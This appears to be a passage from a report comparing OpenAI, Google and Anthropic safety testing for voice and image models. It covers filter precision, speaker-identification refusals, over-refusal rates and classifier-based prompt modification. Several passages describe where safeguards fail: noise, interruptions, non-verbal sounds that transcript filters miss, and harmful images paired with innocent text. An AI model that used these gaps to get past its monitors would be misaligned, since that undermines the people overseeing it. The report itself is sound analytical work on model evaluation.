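- The filter catches all 500 deviations.
- With a precision of 0.96, it must have raised about 521 alarms (500 divided by 0.96), of which 21 were false.
- Those 21 came from 500 normal clips, so the filter wrongly stopped about 4% of them.

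Real conversations would contain far fewer deviations. Suppose the model deviates in 1 conversation in 1,000. Out of 100,000 conversations, the filter would stop all 100 with deviations, along with about 4,160 of the 99,900 normal ones. Only about 2.3% of the roughly 4,260 stopped conversations would contain a deviation.

The general formula, for a filter with perfect recall, is

f = s(1 − P) / ((1 − s)P)

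where *f* is the share of normal clips that the filter wrongly stops, *s* the share of deviations in the test and *P* the precision. If OpenAI had used a realistic mix, with *s* at 1 in 1,000, then *f* would be about 0.004%, or one false alarm in 24,000 normal clips. The same published precision is thus compatible with a filter that hardly anyone notices and with one that interrupts every 25th conversation.

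OpenAI acknowledges that the filter may cut off more non-English conversations than necessary and calls this a product quality problem, which suggests that the false alarms mattered. Precision drops from 0.96 in English to 0.95 in other languages, which means about a quarter more false alarms, assuming an even mix of approved and unapproved voices. Erring in this direction is still defensible, because restarting a conversation is easier than undoing a convincing imitation of somebody's voice.

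### Refusals to identify speakers

OpenAI relied on post-training alone to handle questions about who is speaking. It wanted the model to refuse to name people from their voices, because naming the speaker in a recording of a private individual, or in an obscure recording of a public figure, could help someone spy on them.

GPT-4o was still allowed to identify a speaker from the words in a recording. If someone reads out "four score and seven years ago", the opening of the Gettysburg Address, and the user asks who is speaking, the model should answer Abraham Lincoln. It should refuse to identify a celebrity who says an ordinary sentence. It may also name a speaker who is identified in the recording, such as a caller who gives her name.

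A filter would struggle with this rule. Both "Abraham Lincoln" and the celebrity's name would appear in the transcript of an answer as a name, and only the reason for giving it makes one acceptable and the other not. OpenAI compared an early version of the model with the released one:

| Test | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker when it should | 0.83 | 0.98 |
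| Answers when it should | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Responds correctly to questions about a speaker's traits | 0.60 | 0.84 |

After training, GPT-4o wrongly identified speakers in 2% of the requests it should have refused, down from 17%, and refused 17% of the requests it should have answered, down from 30%. More caution alone would have increased needless refusals, so the training seems to have taught the model something about which requests to refuse.

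OpenAI published how well GPT-4V could recognise faces, but not how well GPT-4o can recognise voices. When the released model refuses to identify a speaker, outsiders therefore can't tell whether it could have named the person correctly or would only have guessed. The card also has no separate score for users who keep trying. OpenAI's later photograph tests showed a gap between ordinary and adversarial prompts, which is a reason to interpret the 0.98 cautiously.

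### Questions about a speaker's traits

OpenAI says GPT-4o should refuse to make ungrounded inferences about a speaker, including their religion, politics, occupation, looks, sexual preference and criminal history. The model should hedge when it answers questions about sensitive traits, including nationality and accent, for example by saying "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent."

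OpenAI gives different reasons for the two rules. Guessing someone's intelligence from their voice is likely to produce a stereotype. The model may well guess an accent correctly, but that could aid surveillance or lead to worse service for people who speak a certain way.

The released model responded correctly 84% of the time, up from 60%. This was the largest improvement among the trained voice behaviours, but the model still failed 16% of the time, and OpenAI lists no filter to catch these failures. The score combines both kinds of question, so a failure could be a remark about how clever someone sounds, which OpenAI meant to prevent, or merely a refusal to describe an accent. These errors do very different harm, so the failure rate is a poor measure of the danger to a speaker.

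### Refusals carried over from text

A user can also ask aloud for something that GPT-4o would refuse in writing, such as instructions for a crime. OpenAI found that the refusals the model had learned from text mostly carried over to speech. To test this, OpenAI generated spoken questions with Voice Engine and scored transcripts of the answers with its usual text classifier.

OpenAI published two sets of results, which do not agree:

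| Result | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Main table of the PDF: answer not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Main table of the PDF: harmless request not refused | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| PDF appendix and web version: answer not unsafe | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| PDF appendix and web version: harmless request not refused | 0.89 | 0.91 |

OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which may come from using different prompts or versions of the model. Both sets of scores support the claim about transfer, since speech and text are never more than two points apart. But the sets differ on how safe the model was, because a score of 0.93 means an unsafe answer to about one prompt in fourteen, while 1.0 means practically none.

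The appendix also has scores for six severe categories, such as extremist propaganda and instructions for self-harm. In speech, the new model scored 0.98 or better in all of them. Its overall safety score in text was 0.99, the same as the GPT-4o model then in production, so adding voice did not visibly weaken the existing text refusals.

Transfer to speech is easier than transfer to GPT-4V's mixed text-and-image prompts, because a spoken prompt has the same words in the same order as the written one. The test used clear synthetic speech, which is close to the most favourable case for transfer.

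### Filters for transcripts and music

Besides relying on transfer, OpenAI runs its existing moderation model on transcripts of what the user says and what GPT-4o answers, and blocks answers in certain high-severity categories. OpenAI doesn't say whether this filter was on during the transfer test, so the 0.93 may reflect the filter as well as the model.

OpenAI applies a stricter rule to erotic and violent speech because it considered such speech more evocative in audio than in text. The moderation model checks only the transcript of the user's request, and blocks the answer if it finds erotic or violent language there. If an innocent question led to a violent answer, OpenAI would have to rely on the model's training or the general filter to stop it.

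Transcripts don't capture sounds without words, and OpenAI notes that its transcript-based measures were not designed for erotic moans, violent screams or gunshots. It also reports some evidence that GPT-4o refuses to produce sound effects in general, which would be a safeguard in the model, but gives no figures.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted material and adapted its text filters, which can recognise lyrics, to spoken conversations. It also built filters to block any output containing music, including tunes, which a text filter cannot detect. During the limited alpha, it instructed the model not to sing at all. OpenAI published no results for these measures and said only that it would track how well they worked.

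### What the synthetic voices left out

Reusing text prompts let OpenAI run many tests with little effort, but the method depends on Voice Engine reading the prompts correctly. Equations, computer code and text that relies on spacing or symbols can't be read aloud properly, so OpenAI left such prompts out or rewrote them. It warns that any remaining errors might come from the synthetic speech rather than from GPT-4o.

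OpenAI also says its tests, which used speech generated by Voice Engine, may have missed the effects of users' intonation, background noise and cross-talk. It did test accents, though only in English. After training GPT-4o on a diverse set of voices, it compared three of its own system voices with 27 samples of English speakers from many countries. The model did marginally but not significantly worse with the human samples on four tests of knowledge and common sense, and OpenAI found no overall difference in what it refused.

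The classifier scored transcripts of the model's spoken answers, so it could not detect a strange noise, a threatening tone or a change of speaker. OpenAI evaluated the audio itself only where it had to, as with the voice filter.

The gap matters because OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence from testers that the model's safety behaviour weakened with poor sound quality, background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted the model while it was speaking. OpenAI gives no numbers and describes its countermeasures for this group of problems as nascent or still in development. The accidental voice imitations also involved noise. Both safeguards, the trained refusals and the preset voice, may therefore work less well in a noisy car than in any of the main tests.

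### Persuasion and attachment

Red-teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information and invent conspiracy theories. This was an old problem with text, but they feared that an emphatic or emotional voice would make the falsehoods more convincing.

OpenAI tested persuasion by voice with more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Participants either listened to a recording or held a conversation, with GPT-4o or a human as the speaker, and OpenAI measured how far their party preferences moved. The AI recordings had 78% of the effect of the human recordings, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. A week later, the effects of GPT-4o had nearly vanished. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice as low based on these results. Red-teamers had been particularly concerned about emotional speech, but OpenAI does not say whether the AI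 spoke emotionally in these trials.

Some early testers seemed to grow attached to the model. One told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought such remarks were harmless in themselves but worth studying over longer periods. It reasoned that a human-sounding voice might make people trust the model too much or spend less time with others, and in 2024 it had no test for these effects.

### Images: no new risk, by OpenAI's account

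The card covers image input safety mainly in a footnote. OpenAI evaluated text and vision, updated its safeguards and found "no incremental risks" beyond those in its GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards. It published no new refusal rates for photographs of people and no separate results for video, although the phase 4 testers had used video.

The statement concerns added danger and leaves out needless refusals, which the o1 card later showed to be common in GPT-4o's handling of images.

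The card does describe how well GPT-4o reads scientific figures. The model could sometimes recognise a protein family from a picture of its structure, or interpret contamination in a bacterial culture. It often misread text, especially scientific terms and genetic sequences, and made frequent errors with multi-panel figures. GPT-4V had shown similar weaknesses. Testers in phase 3 had tried image output, which reached the public later with its own safeguards.

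### OpenAI's voice models of 2025

OpenAI also sells its voice models to developers through the Realtime API, an interface for live audio. In August 2025 it released gpt-realtime, described in *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025). The same update let voice applications accept images and connect to telephone calls.

gpt-realtime may have inherited GPT-4o's voice training. Willison (2025), in *Introducing gpt-realtime*, noticed that its training data ended in October 2023, as GPT-4o's did, whereas GPT-5's ended almost a year later. It also had the same limits on the length of conversations and answers as the preview model it seemed to replace, which OpenAI had described as a variant of GPT-4o. However, a shared cut-off date does not show what OpenAI changed in post-training.

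According to eWeek's *OpenAI Releases Its Most Advanced AI Speech Model & Realtime API Updates*, gpt-realtime kept the eight existing preset voices and added two, Cedar and Marin.

### GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-Live

In May 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model that can reason through a request while it keeps talking. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) contains scores for reasoning and following instructions, but no safety test results. The safeguards it describes are all outside the model. Classifiers monitor sessions and can halt a conversation, developers can add their own checks, and the usage policies forbid deception. Developers must also tell people they are talking to an AI unless it is obvious. The safety section doesn't mention preset voices or trained refusals.

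Two months later, OpenAI published much more in its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), dated 8 July. The card covers GPT-Live-1, for paying ChatGPT users, and a smaller version for everyone else. Both can pass difficult work to OpenAI's other models.

The filters have more options than GPT-4o's, which could only block an answer or end the conversation. The newer filters check both sides of the conversation as it happens, and can steer the reply, interrupt it with a spoken safety message or show sources of help as text. In higher-risk cases, the system ends the call.

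OpenAI built two new sets of tests for voice. For one it took real recordings from users who had agreed to share them. For the other it wrote difficult prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the table compares GPT-Live-1 with the latest version of Advanced Voice Mode (AVM):

| Category | AVM, real | GPT-Live-1, real | AVM, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
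|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The gains are large, but the choice of prompts exaggerates them. OpenAI built the set of real recordings around cases that the old models had handled badly. A new model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses would also have scored better on this set. OpenAI says that neither set reflects how often the models fail in normal use.

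For the same reason, Advanced Voice Mode's low scores don't disprove the transfer from text to voice that OpenAI reported in 2024. They do show that the voice product gave poor answers in many hard cases, even though text and voice had scored nearly the same on older prompts.

OpenAI had left emotional reliance for future study in the GPT-4o card, but now measured it with both synthetic and real prompts. GPT-Live-1 did much better than its predecessor on the synthetic prompts and slightly worse on the real ones, though OpenAI calls the drop statistically insignificant. OpenAI explains that real users bring longer histories and ambiguous situations, and keep pressing the model. A synthetic prompt with a clear violation is a narrower test.

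The real recordings improve on having Voice Engine read out old text, but OpenAI's description does not make clear whether the model received the audio or only a transcript. OpenAI says it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and evaluated that. If the model received only the transcript, the test did not cover the recordings' noise and tone. For the synthetic set, OpenAI states that it used audio as input.

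OpenAI also had red-teamers test GPT-Live without any of the outer safeguards, which is the right way to find out what the training achieves. They started with a version that had no safety training and returned for two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. Their tests included impersonation, speaker identification, childlike voices and distorted audio. OpenAI says the later rounds validated its fixes, but it did not publish scores.

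Unlike the 2024 card, the GPT-Live card gives no refusal rate for speaker identification, no score for inferences about a speaker and no precision or recall for a voice filter. It doesn't mention whether GPT-Live still has such a filter. On imitation, it reports only that voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default" in early red-teaming. This could mean that the model kept to its assigned voice even before safety training, which would be a change from GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't explain what led to this result.

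### Custom voices and GPT-Live-1.1

On 10 September 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-Live-1 to developers with telephone support and custom voices, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. For GPT-4o it had allowed only voices it had selected, and the filter compared the output with those. Once developers can bring other voices, a match between the output and the chosen voice no longer proves that the voice is safe. Much then depends on who may create a custom voice and whose recordings they may use, which access rules control more than training does.

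ilsoftware.it's *OpenAI lancia le API per le conversazioni vocali con GPT-Live-1* reports that OpenAI also expanded its own range of voices to cover more accents, dialects and languages. In 2024, red-teamers had noticed that GPT-4o sometimes spoke other languages with a foreign accent.

OpenAI then released GPT-Live-1.1 to paying ChatGPT users on 15 October and to developers on 19 November. The model has its own system card, listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site. OpenAI now reports voice and image results separately. Its October update on its text models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on vision, while the GPT-Live models have their own cards.

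GPT-Live-1.1 did worse than its predecessor, GPT-Live-1, on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence, according to the Belarusian technology site kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*. The article adds that OpenAI tested the model without the safeguards of the public versions. OpenAI intends to look into the causes of the declines. The Spanish-language Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, citing an analysis by i-SCOOP, calls the declines in the ChatGPT version significant but says the API version improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories.

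If both reports are right, two versions of a model with the same name behave differently even without filters. The difference would then have to come from their post-training or instructions, and a developer could not assume that results for the ChatGPT version apply to the version on sale.

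## Gemini: Google's image and audio safety tests

Google trained Gemini on text, images, audio and video together from the start. In *Gemini* (2023), the report on Gemini 1.0, the Gemini Team asked whether one jointly trained model could match systems built for a single medium, and the benchmark results suggested that it could. But the team found that text-only safety examples were "ineffective" when a harmful request combined text with an image, so it made separate examples that included images.

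Developers rarely report so directly that safety training failed to transfer. GPT-4o's text refusals mostly carried over to speech, where the request is still in words. With an image, the harmful part of the request can be in the photograph instead of the text. A user who photographs a neighbour's bicycle lock and types "How do I get this open?" has written nothing that a text example would teach the model to refuse. The Gemini Team published no figures for its finding, so it is unclear whether the text examples had no effect on image requests or just too small an effect.

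Gemini 1.0 also accepted sound. Google's Universal Speech Model, a separate network, turned it into numbers that kept nuances a transcript would lose. The team describes special safety examples for images but none for audio, and doesn't say whether Gemini also refused spoken requests that it would refuse in text.

### Development and assurance evaluations

Google's developers use development evaluations to improve a model during training. A group outside the development team runs assurance evaluations for governance and review, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone. This group withholds its prompts from the developers and shares only general findings with them. A model can learn to handle the particular prompts its developers test it on, and prompts they have never seen show whether it has learned anything broader.

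For images, Google asked experienced content moderators to find pictures and write provocative questions about them, then split the material into a development set and an assurance set. The team chose this method over generating hostile images, which might not have reflected the variety of pictures that users upload. People judged the model's answers. For video, Google created the prompts with more than 1,000 employees from 39 countries and regions.

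The *Gemini* report has findings on harmful content and bias for text, images and video, but none for audio. Google's risk assessment of the API models likewise lists only text, image and video input.

Google ran the content tests without the safety filters that normally protect users, so the results describe the trained model alone. OpenAI's result for GPT-4V's screenshots combined the model with a filter. Google described its results only in words and gave no violation rate for images or video. Early models could produce captions that broke Google's rules when testers gave them hostile images and questions. After Google added safety training for images, it saw "notable improvements" in the Pro and Ultra models. On video, both models did worst on hate and dangerous content, partly because they invented things or drew conclusions that the footage did not support.

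### The fixes for image input

Google's first fix was to remove high-risk material, such as dangerous images, from the data before training so that the model would not produce such content unprompted. This filtering matters more for Gemini than for GPT-4V, because Google designed Gemini to generate images as well as read them.

Google did most of the safety work in post-training. It listed about 20 types of harm and collected requests for each. Policy experts wrote some requests after seeing the model fail, language models generated others from policy instructions and keywords, and automated red-teaming found more. People supplied good answers to some of these requests. For others, a language model revised draft answers and chose between them, following a version of Google's content policy written as instructions. Google then trained Gemini to imitate the answers, a step known as supervised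 fine-tuning.

Google then used reinforcement learning. People compared several answers to the same harmful request, and Google trained a second model to predict their preferences and adjusted Gemini towards answers that model scored highly. Google says it made supervised examples with images, but doesn't say how many, or whether the reinforcement learning comparisons also included images.

Adding images to post-training could have made Gemini worse at text. To check, Google had raters compare the quality of ordinary answers from a model trained with the image examples and one trained without them. On a scale from -1.5 to 1.5, the difference on text tasks was 0.01 ± 0.01. Google reports no such comparison for text safety.

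Google also applied safety filters with preset thresholds by default when developers used Gemini 1.0 Ultra through the API. Google Cloud's current guide, *Safety (Responsible AI)*, suggests that developers also use a second, cheaper Gemini model to check the main model's inputs and outputs. This filter can examine images, video and audio directly, so it could catch a threatening tone or a scream, which OpenAI's transcript filters for GPT-4o could not. It adds cost and delay, and Google warns that it may very rarely miss something. Because the two models are related, an image that misleads one may well mislead the other.

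Outsiders compare the responses of a model's app and API to distinguish the effects of filters from those of training. This comparison is harder to interpret for Gemini 1.0 because Google made two post-trained variants, one for its own chat apps and one for the API. If the app refused a request that the API answered, the cause could be different weights rather than a filter.

### Questions about people in photographs

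The Gemini Team tested for ungrounded inferences with questions such as "What level of education does this person have?" Some of the pictures contained the answer, such as those showing someone doing a job that requires a particular qualification. Human annotators recorded whether the model refused and, if it answered, whether it relied on something visible in the picture. A model that refused every question about people would therefore not look ideal on this test, although it could have on OpenAI's test of GPT-4V.

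Google found that Gemini could make ungrounded inferences when asked to, but saw no consistent pattern of it doing so more often for some skin tones or gender appearances than for others. Google published no rate, whereas OpenAI reported that GPT-4V refused all such requests in its test. GPT-4V was probably more cautious, but the size of the difference is unknown without a rate for Gemini.

The team also compared how well Gemini described people of different skin tones and gender appearances, scoring each caption by its similarity to human-written ones. The team found no large differences, but cautioned that the human captions could be biased. In a separate test, Gemini recognised pictures less well when they came from poorer regions or from outside North America and Europe.

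Google does not publish how often Gemini refuses to name people in photographs. Its listed policies for Gemini 1.0 cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and malicious content. Google considered whether people could misuse the model for surveillance, but it lists no rule against identifying someone from a photograph. This fits Woolf's test, in which Gemini named Barack Obama. Google may not have trained it to refuse such requests, at least for famous people.

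### Scores without a starting point

Google began publishing image safety figures in 2025, reporting them as changes from an earlier model. The first to attract attention were for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model. According to the OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), Google's tests found 4.1% more unsafe text and 9.6% more unsafe image captions than with its predecessor, which the news site AiNews identified as Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*. At the time, Google was planning to open Gemini to children under 13, with parental controls.

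Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, used the same kind of comparison in later cards. The table combines the figures for 2.5 Flash with those in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026):

| Model | Compared with | Text safety | Image safety | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1% worse | 9.6% worse | – |
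| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.4% better | 3.1% worse | 3.7% worse |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10% worse | 0.33% better | 0.08% better |

Readers have to infer whether the changes reported for the two newer models are improvements. Google prints the image result for Gemini 3 Pro as "+3.1% (non-egregious)". It uses "non-egregious" for losses that its reviewers did not consider serious, so the plus sign evidently means more violations. The same label appears beside the 3.7% for unjustified refusals, Google's term for over-refusal. Google still describes Gemini 3 Pro as better than 2.5 Pro on safety, with unjustified refusals kept low.

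In both newer models, text and image safety moved in opposite directions. In 2.5 Flash, both got worse, but image safety fell by more than twice as much. Joint training therefore hasn't made the two change together, which agrees with what the Gemini Team found in version 1.0. The 3.1 Pro changes are too small to add much evidence.

Google calls the changes in the two newer cards absolute percentages, presumably meaning percentage points. A card would show the same 3.1-point rise whether the violation rate went from 2% to 5.1%, more than doubling violations, or from 40% to 43.1%, which users would hardly notice.

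The changes do set a minimum for the earlier rates, because a rate cannot fall below zero. If text violations fell by 10.4 points, at least 10.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in that test must have broken the rules. Likewise, at least 3.1% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers about images must have done so. These rates are based on Google's automatic grader. Google's reviewers found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor cases, so the share of serious violations was probably much lower.

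Readers also can't add the changes together to find a long-term trend, because Google states in both cards that it has improved its tests and that the results are not directly comparable with earlier cards. For example, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain of 0.33 points to the previous change gives a total 2.8 points worse than 2.5 Pro on images, but this total is not a reliable comparison of the two models.

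Google does not say how many prompts it used. If about 5% of answers broke the rules, it would have needed more than 30,000 prompts for each model to distinguish a change of 0.33 percentage points from chance. It would have needed fewer if both models answered the same prompts and usually got the same result. Google expects some variation in these scores and says Gemini 3.1 Pro's results were consistent with those of its predecessor.

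The published scores also come from the less independent kind of test, which Google ran during development and graded automatically. For Gemini 1.0, people had judged the image answers. The Gemini 3 Pro card no longer mentions assurance evaluations by name, but it describes manual red-teaming by specialists outside the development team, who found safety similar to or better than that of 2.5 Pro. Google gives no separate red-teaming result for images.

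The image test measures compliance with Google's content policies. The six that Google lists for Gemini 3 Pro cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. A model could presumably name everyone it recognised in photographs without doing worse on this test, so even an absolute rate would not show how Gemini treats strangers in them.

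The refusal score measures whether the model can answer borderline prompts while remaining safe. It is similarly broad because Google does not separate prompts with images from prompts without them. The distinction matters because GPT-4o needlessly refused many requests with images.

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google lists dataset filtering, conditional pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and product-level safety filters among its safeguards. Conditional pre-training usually means labelling the training data, for example by toxicity, so that developers can later use the labels to steer the model, but Google doesn't explain its own version. Google also doesn't say which safeguard protects against which risk, so readers can't use this list to trace the 3.1-point loss on images to a particular safeguard.

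### Gemini 4 Argon

Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon, its main model of autumn 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 14 pages in the model card and 217 in a separate safety report. He summarised the card's scores for safety, tone and refusals as "number is better".

His main complaint about the comparisons was that Google switched between two older models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In a hypothetical case where 3.8 Flash broke the rules in 4% of answers, 3.1 Pro in 2% and Argon in 3%, Google could truthfully report an improvement over Flash even though Argon was worse than Pro.

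Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate headings for model training and for inference-time safeguards, which operate while the model is answering. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, these safeguards include classifiers, pattern-matching rules, monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and "introspection probes", which presumably detect signs of trouble in the network's internal activity. The probes don't change the model's weights, so they work more like a filter than like safety training. Mowshowitz would have liked more detail on the safeguards, which Google described only vaguely to protect trade secrets.

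### Speech: cards without rules on voices

*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) explains that Gemini 1.5 could transcribe, translate and answer questions about recordings, while Google trained Gemini 2.5 to produce speech as well. The newer model can turn text into speech or answer aloud in a live conversation. This raises the same two issues that OpenAI faced with GPT-4o, namely whether the model identifies speakers by their voices and whether it imitates them.

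Google now publishes separate cards for its audio models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists cards for Gemini 3.1 Flash Audio (April 2026), Gemini 3.5 Audio (26 August) and Gemini 3.8 Audio (24 September). The 3.8 family includes models for live conversation and text-to-speech.

The August card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), covers a live speech translator and two transcription models. It contains no safety scores and no rules on identifying speakers or imitating voices. Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for policies, risks and safeguards. But Gemini 3 Pro produces only text, and the six policies listed in its card concern the content of a model's output and don't mention whose voice it uses.

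Google says in its list of limitations that the translator's voice may change unexpectedly after a long pause, or get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. The second problem suggests that the translator is meant to vary its voice with the speaker, though Google doesn't say whether it copies anyone's voice. OpenAI treated unplanned voice changes in GPT-4o as a safety risk and built a filter against them, whereas Google presents them as a quality issue and describes no such filter in the card.

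Google DeepMind (2026) reports evaluations and red-teaming for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which holds spoken conversations, and again refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's limitations. One safeguard for the sound itself is SynthID, an inaudible watermark that lets software recognise audio as AI-generated. All audio from the model contains it, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*. The watermark can help expose a faked recording afterwards, but it doesn't stop the model from producing an imitation, and someone who hears one over the telephone wouldn't notice the mark.

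Google's published material on these audio models has nothing comparable to the refusal rate for speaker identification or the filter scores that OpenAI published for GPT-4o in 2024, though Google may well have internal rules and tests for voices. OpenAI left these figures out of its GPT-Live card in 2026, so by then neither company was giving outsiders a way to measure the problem.

### Safety documents that came after the model

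Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. This appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where it had agreed to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. A Google DeepMind spokesperson first told Fortune on 2 April that the company had run development and assurance evaluations before the release, and that a report with model cards was "forthcoming".

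Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. Fortune reported that a governance expert called it meagre, and Google said it would release a fuller safety report once per model family. Google had already written in the card that the next such report would come after the 2.5 series became generally available, and repeated this in the May update, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025). The *Gemini 2.5* report is dated 17 June, eleven weeks after the spokesperson's first reply.

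Google replied that it had tested the model, but the complaint was that it had not published the results. Nothing in Fortune's reporting suggests that Google skipped its tests. But people were using the model before they could see any results, including those on images, and a developer choosing between models in early April had only Google's assurance. Fortune noted that OpenAI also released a model, GPT-4.1, without a safety report because it did not consider it a frontier model.

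One critic quoted by Fortune feared that a single report per model family would leave out specialised versions, which can behave very differently from the model they are based on. Google has since given many versions their own cards, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has its own safety scores even though it is based on Gemini 3 Pro. The fear looks more justified for audio, because the card for Gemini 3.5 Audio, also based on Gemini 3 Pro, has no content safety results of its own.

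The order of events is less clear for Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported that it was already rolling out to members of Fairwind, Google's access programme for governments and trusted partners, and that paying API customers and subscribers would follow. Google's safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), appeared on 13 October. The index gives the same date for the model card, but that is the date of its latest update, so Google may have given the first users an earlier version of the card.

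## Claude: Anthropic's image policy and its refusal to name people

Google reported Gemini's image safety scores as changes from an earlier model, without giving that model's scores. Anthropic published plain counts for its first models to accept images, the Claude 3 family of March 2024. The family has three sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku from largest to smallest, and all three answer only in text. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (Anthropic, 2024), the card for the whole family, gives the number of safe answers from Opus and Sonnet to 378 prompts that combined images with text.

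Anthropic describes the models' training only in general terms. It used human feedback and Constitutional AI, its method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. For Claude 3, it added a principle on respect for disability rights. OpenAI and Google both said they had made safety examples with images. Anthropic doesn't mention any in its account of the training, so readers can't tell whether Claude learned to handle harmful images from such examples or mostly from text.

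### The 378-prompt exercise

Anthropic's Trust & Safety team, which enforces the company's usage rules, held conversations of several turns with the models about sensitive or harmful subjects. These included child safety, weapons, hate speech, violent extremism, fraud and illegal drugs. For each image and conversation, Anthropic recorded two pass/fail judgements:

- **Harmless:** did the answer comply with the usage policy, the terms of service and the principles used in training?
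- **Desirable:** did the model describe the material accurately and give a thorough, informative answer?

A model that refused everything would pass the first test and fail the second.

| Model | Harmless answers | Rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 370 of 378 | 97.9% | 8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 375 of 378 | 99.2% | 3 |

In its written account, Anthropic gives rates only for harmlessness. It names two problems with the quality of the answers but doesn't say how common they were.

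Because Anthropic gave the number of prompts, outsiders can work out how much the scores could vary by chance. With 8 failures in 378, Opus's true failure rate on prompts like these could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%. The gap between the two models could also be due to chance, even if both failed on some of the same prompts.

If Sonnet really was safer, it may simply have been more cautious. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (June 2024) reports results on XSTest, a set of text prompts that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Claude 3 Sonnet wrongly refused 36.6% of the harmless requests, and Opus 8.3%. But Opus refused harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, slightly more often than Sonnet did, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

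### Misread pictures and harmful pictures with innocent text

Anthropic found two weaknesses in answers that were harmless but unsatisfactory. One was that the model sometimes misread the image, which Anthropic calls hallucination. This can make a model look safer than it is. If a model mistakes a weapon for a garden tool and gives gardening advice, it passes the harmlessness test without recognising any danger. A later model with better vision might recognise the weapon and give a worse answer.

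In others, the model failed to identify or flag a harmful image, especially when the text beside it seemed innocent. For example, if a user uploaded a photograph of an extremist group's banner and asked how to get the creases out, Claude could explain how to iron cloth without commenting on the banner. OpenAI and Google had trouble with similar cases.

Anthropic said it was using these cases to improve Claude 3 and its other models. That could mean further post-training, but the company doesn't say whether the cases became training examples, new tests or material for its filters.

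### Prompt modification

Anthropic also runs classifiers on users' prompts to detect breaches of its usage policy as they happen. The response depends on how serious the breach is:

- If a classifier flags a prompt, the system adds an instruction telling Claude to respond more cautiously. Anthropic calls this "prompt modification".
- If the prompt is particularly severe or harmful, the system blocks Claude from answering at all.
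- If a user keeps breaking the rules, Anthropic may end their access.

Prompt modification leaves the weights unchanged, but Claude still writes the answer, so the modification's effect depends on how well Claude learned in training to follow such instructions. A false alarm does less damage than with OpenAI's voice filter, because the user still gets a reply, while that filter ends the conversation. But the user may never find out about the added instruction, and an outside tester could easily mistake the cautious answer for the result of safety training alone.

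Anthropic also doesn't say whether prompt modification was switched on for the 378-prompt exercise. If it was, the 97.9% applies to Opus with extra warnings on some prompts, and the model alone might have done worse.

The usage policy covers both text and images, but Anthropic doesn't say in the card whether the classifiers check images or only typed text. A classifier that checked only typed text would not flag the question about the creased banner. In its developer guide from the same period, Anthropic states that Claude "will not process" explicit images that violate the policy. This could mean that a filter blocks the image before it reaches the model, or that the model is trained to refuse.

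Anthropic was still adding instructions this way two years later. The image reminder in Claude Opus 4.7's prompt is one of six that Anthropic may send when a classifier flags the user's message or some other condition applies. Any image upload might trigger it, so its name doesn't prove that a classifier looks at pictures.

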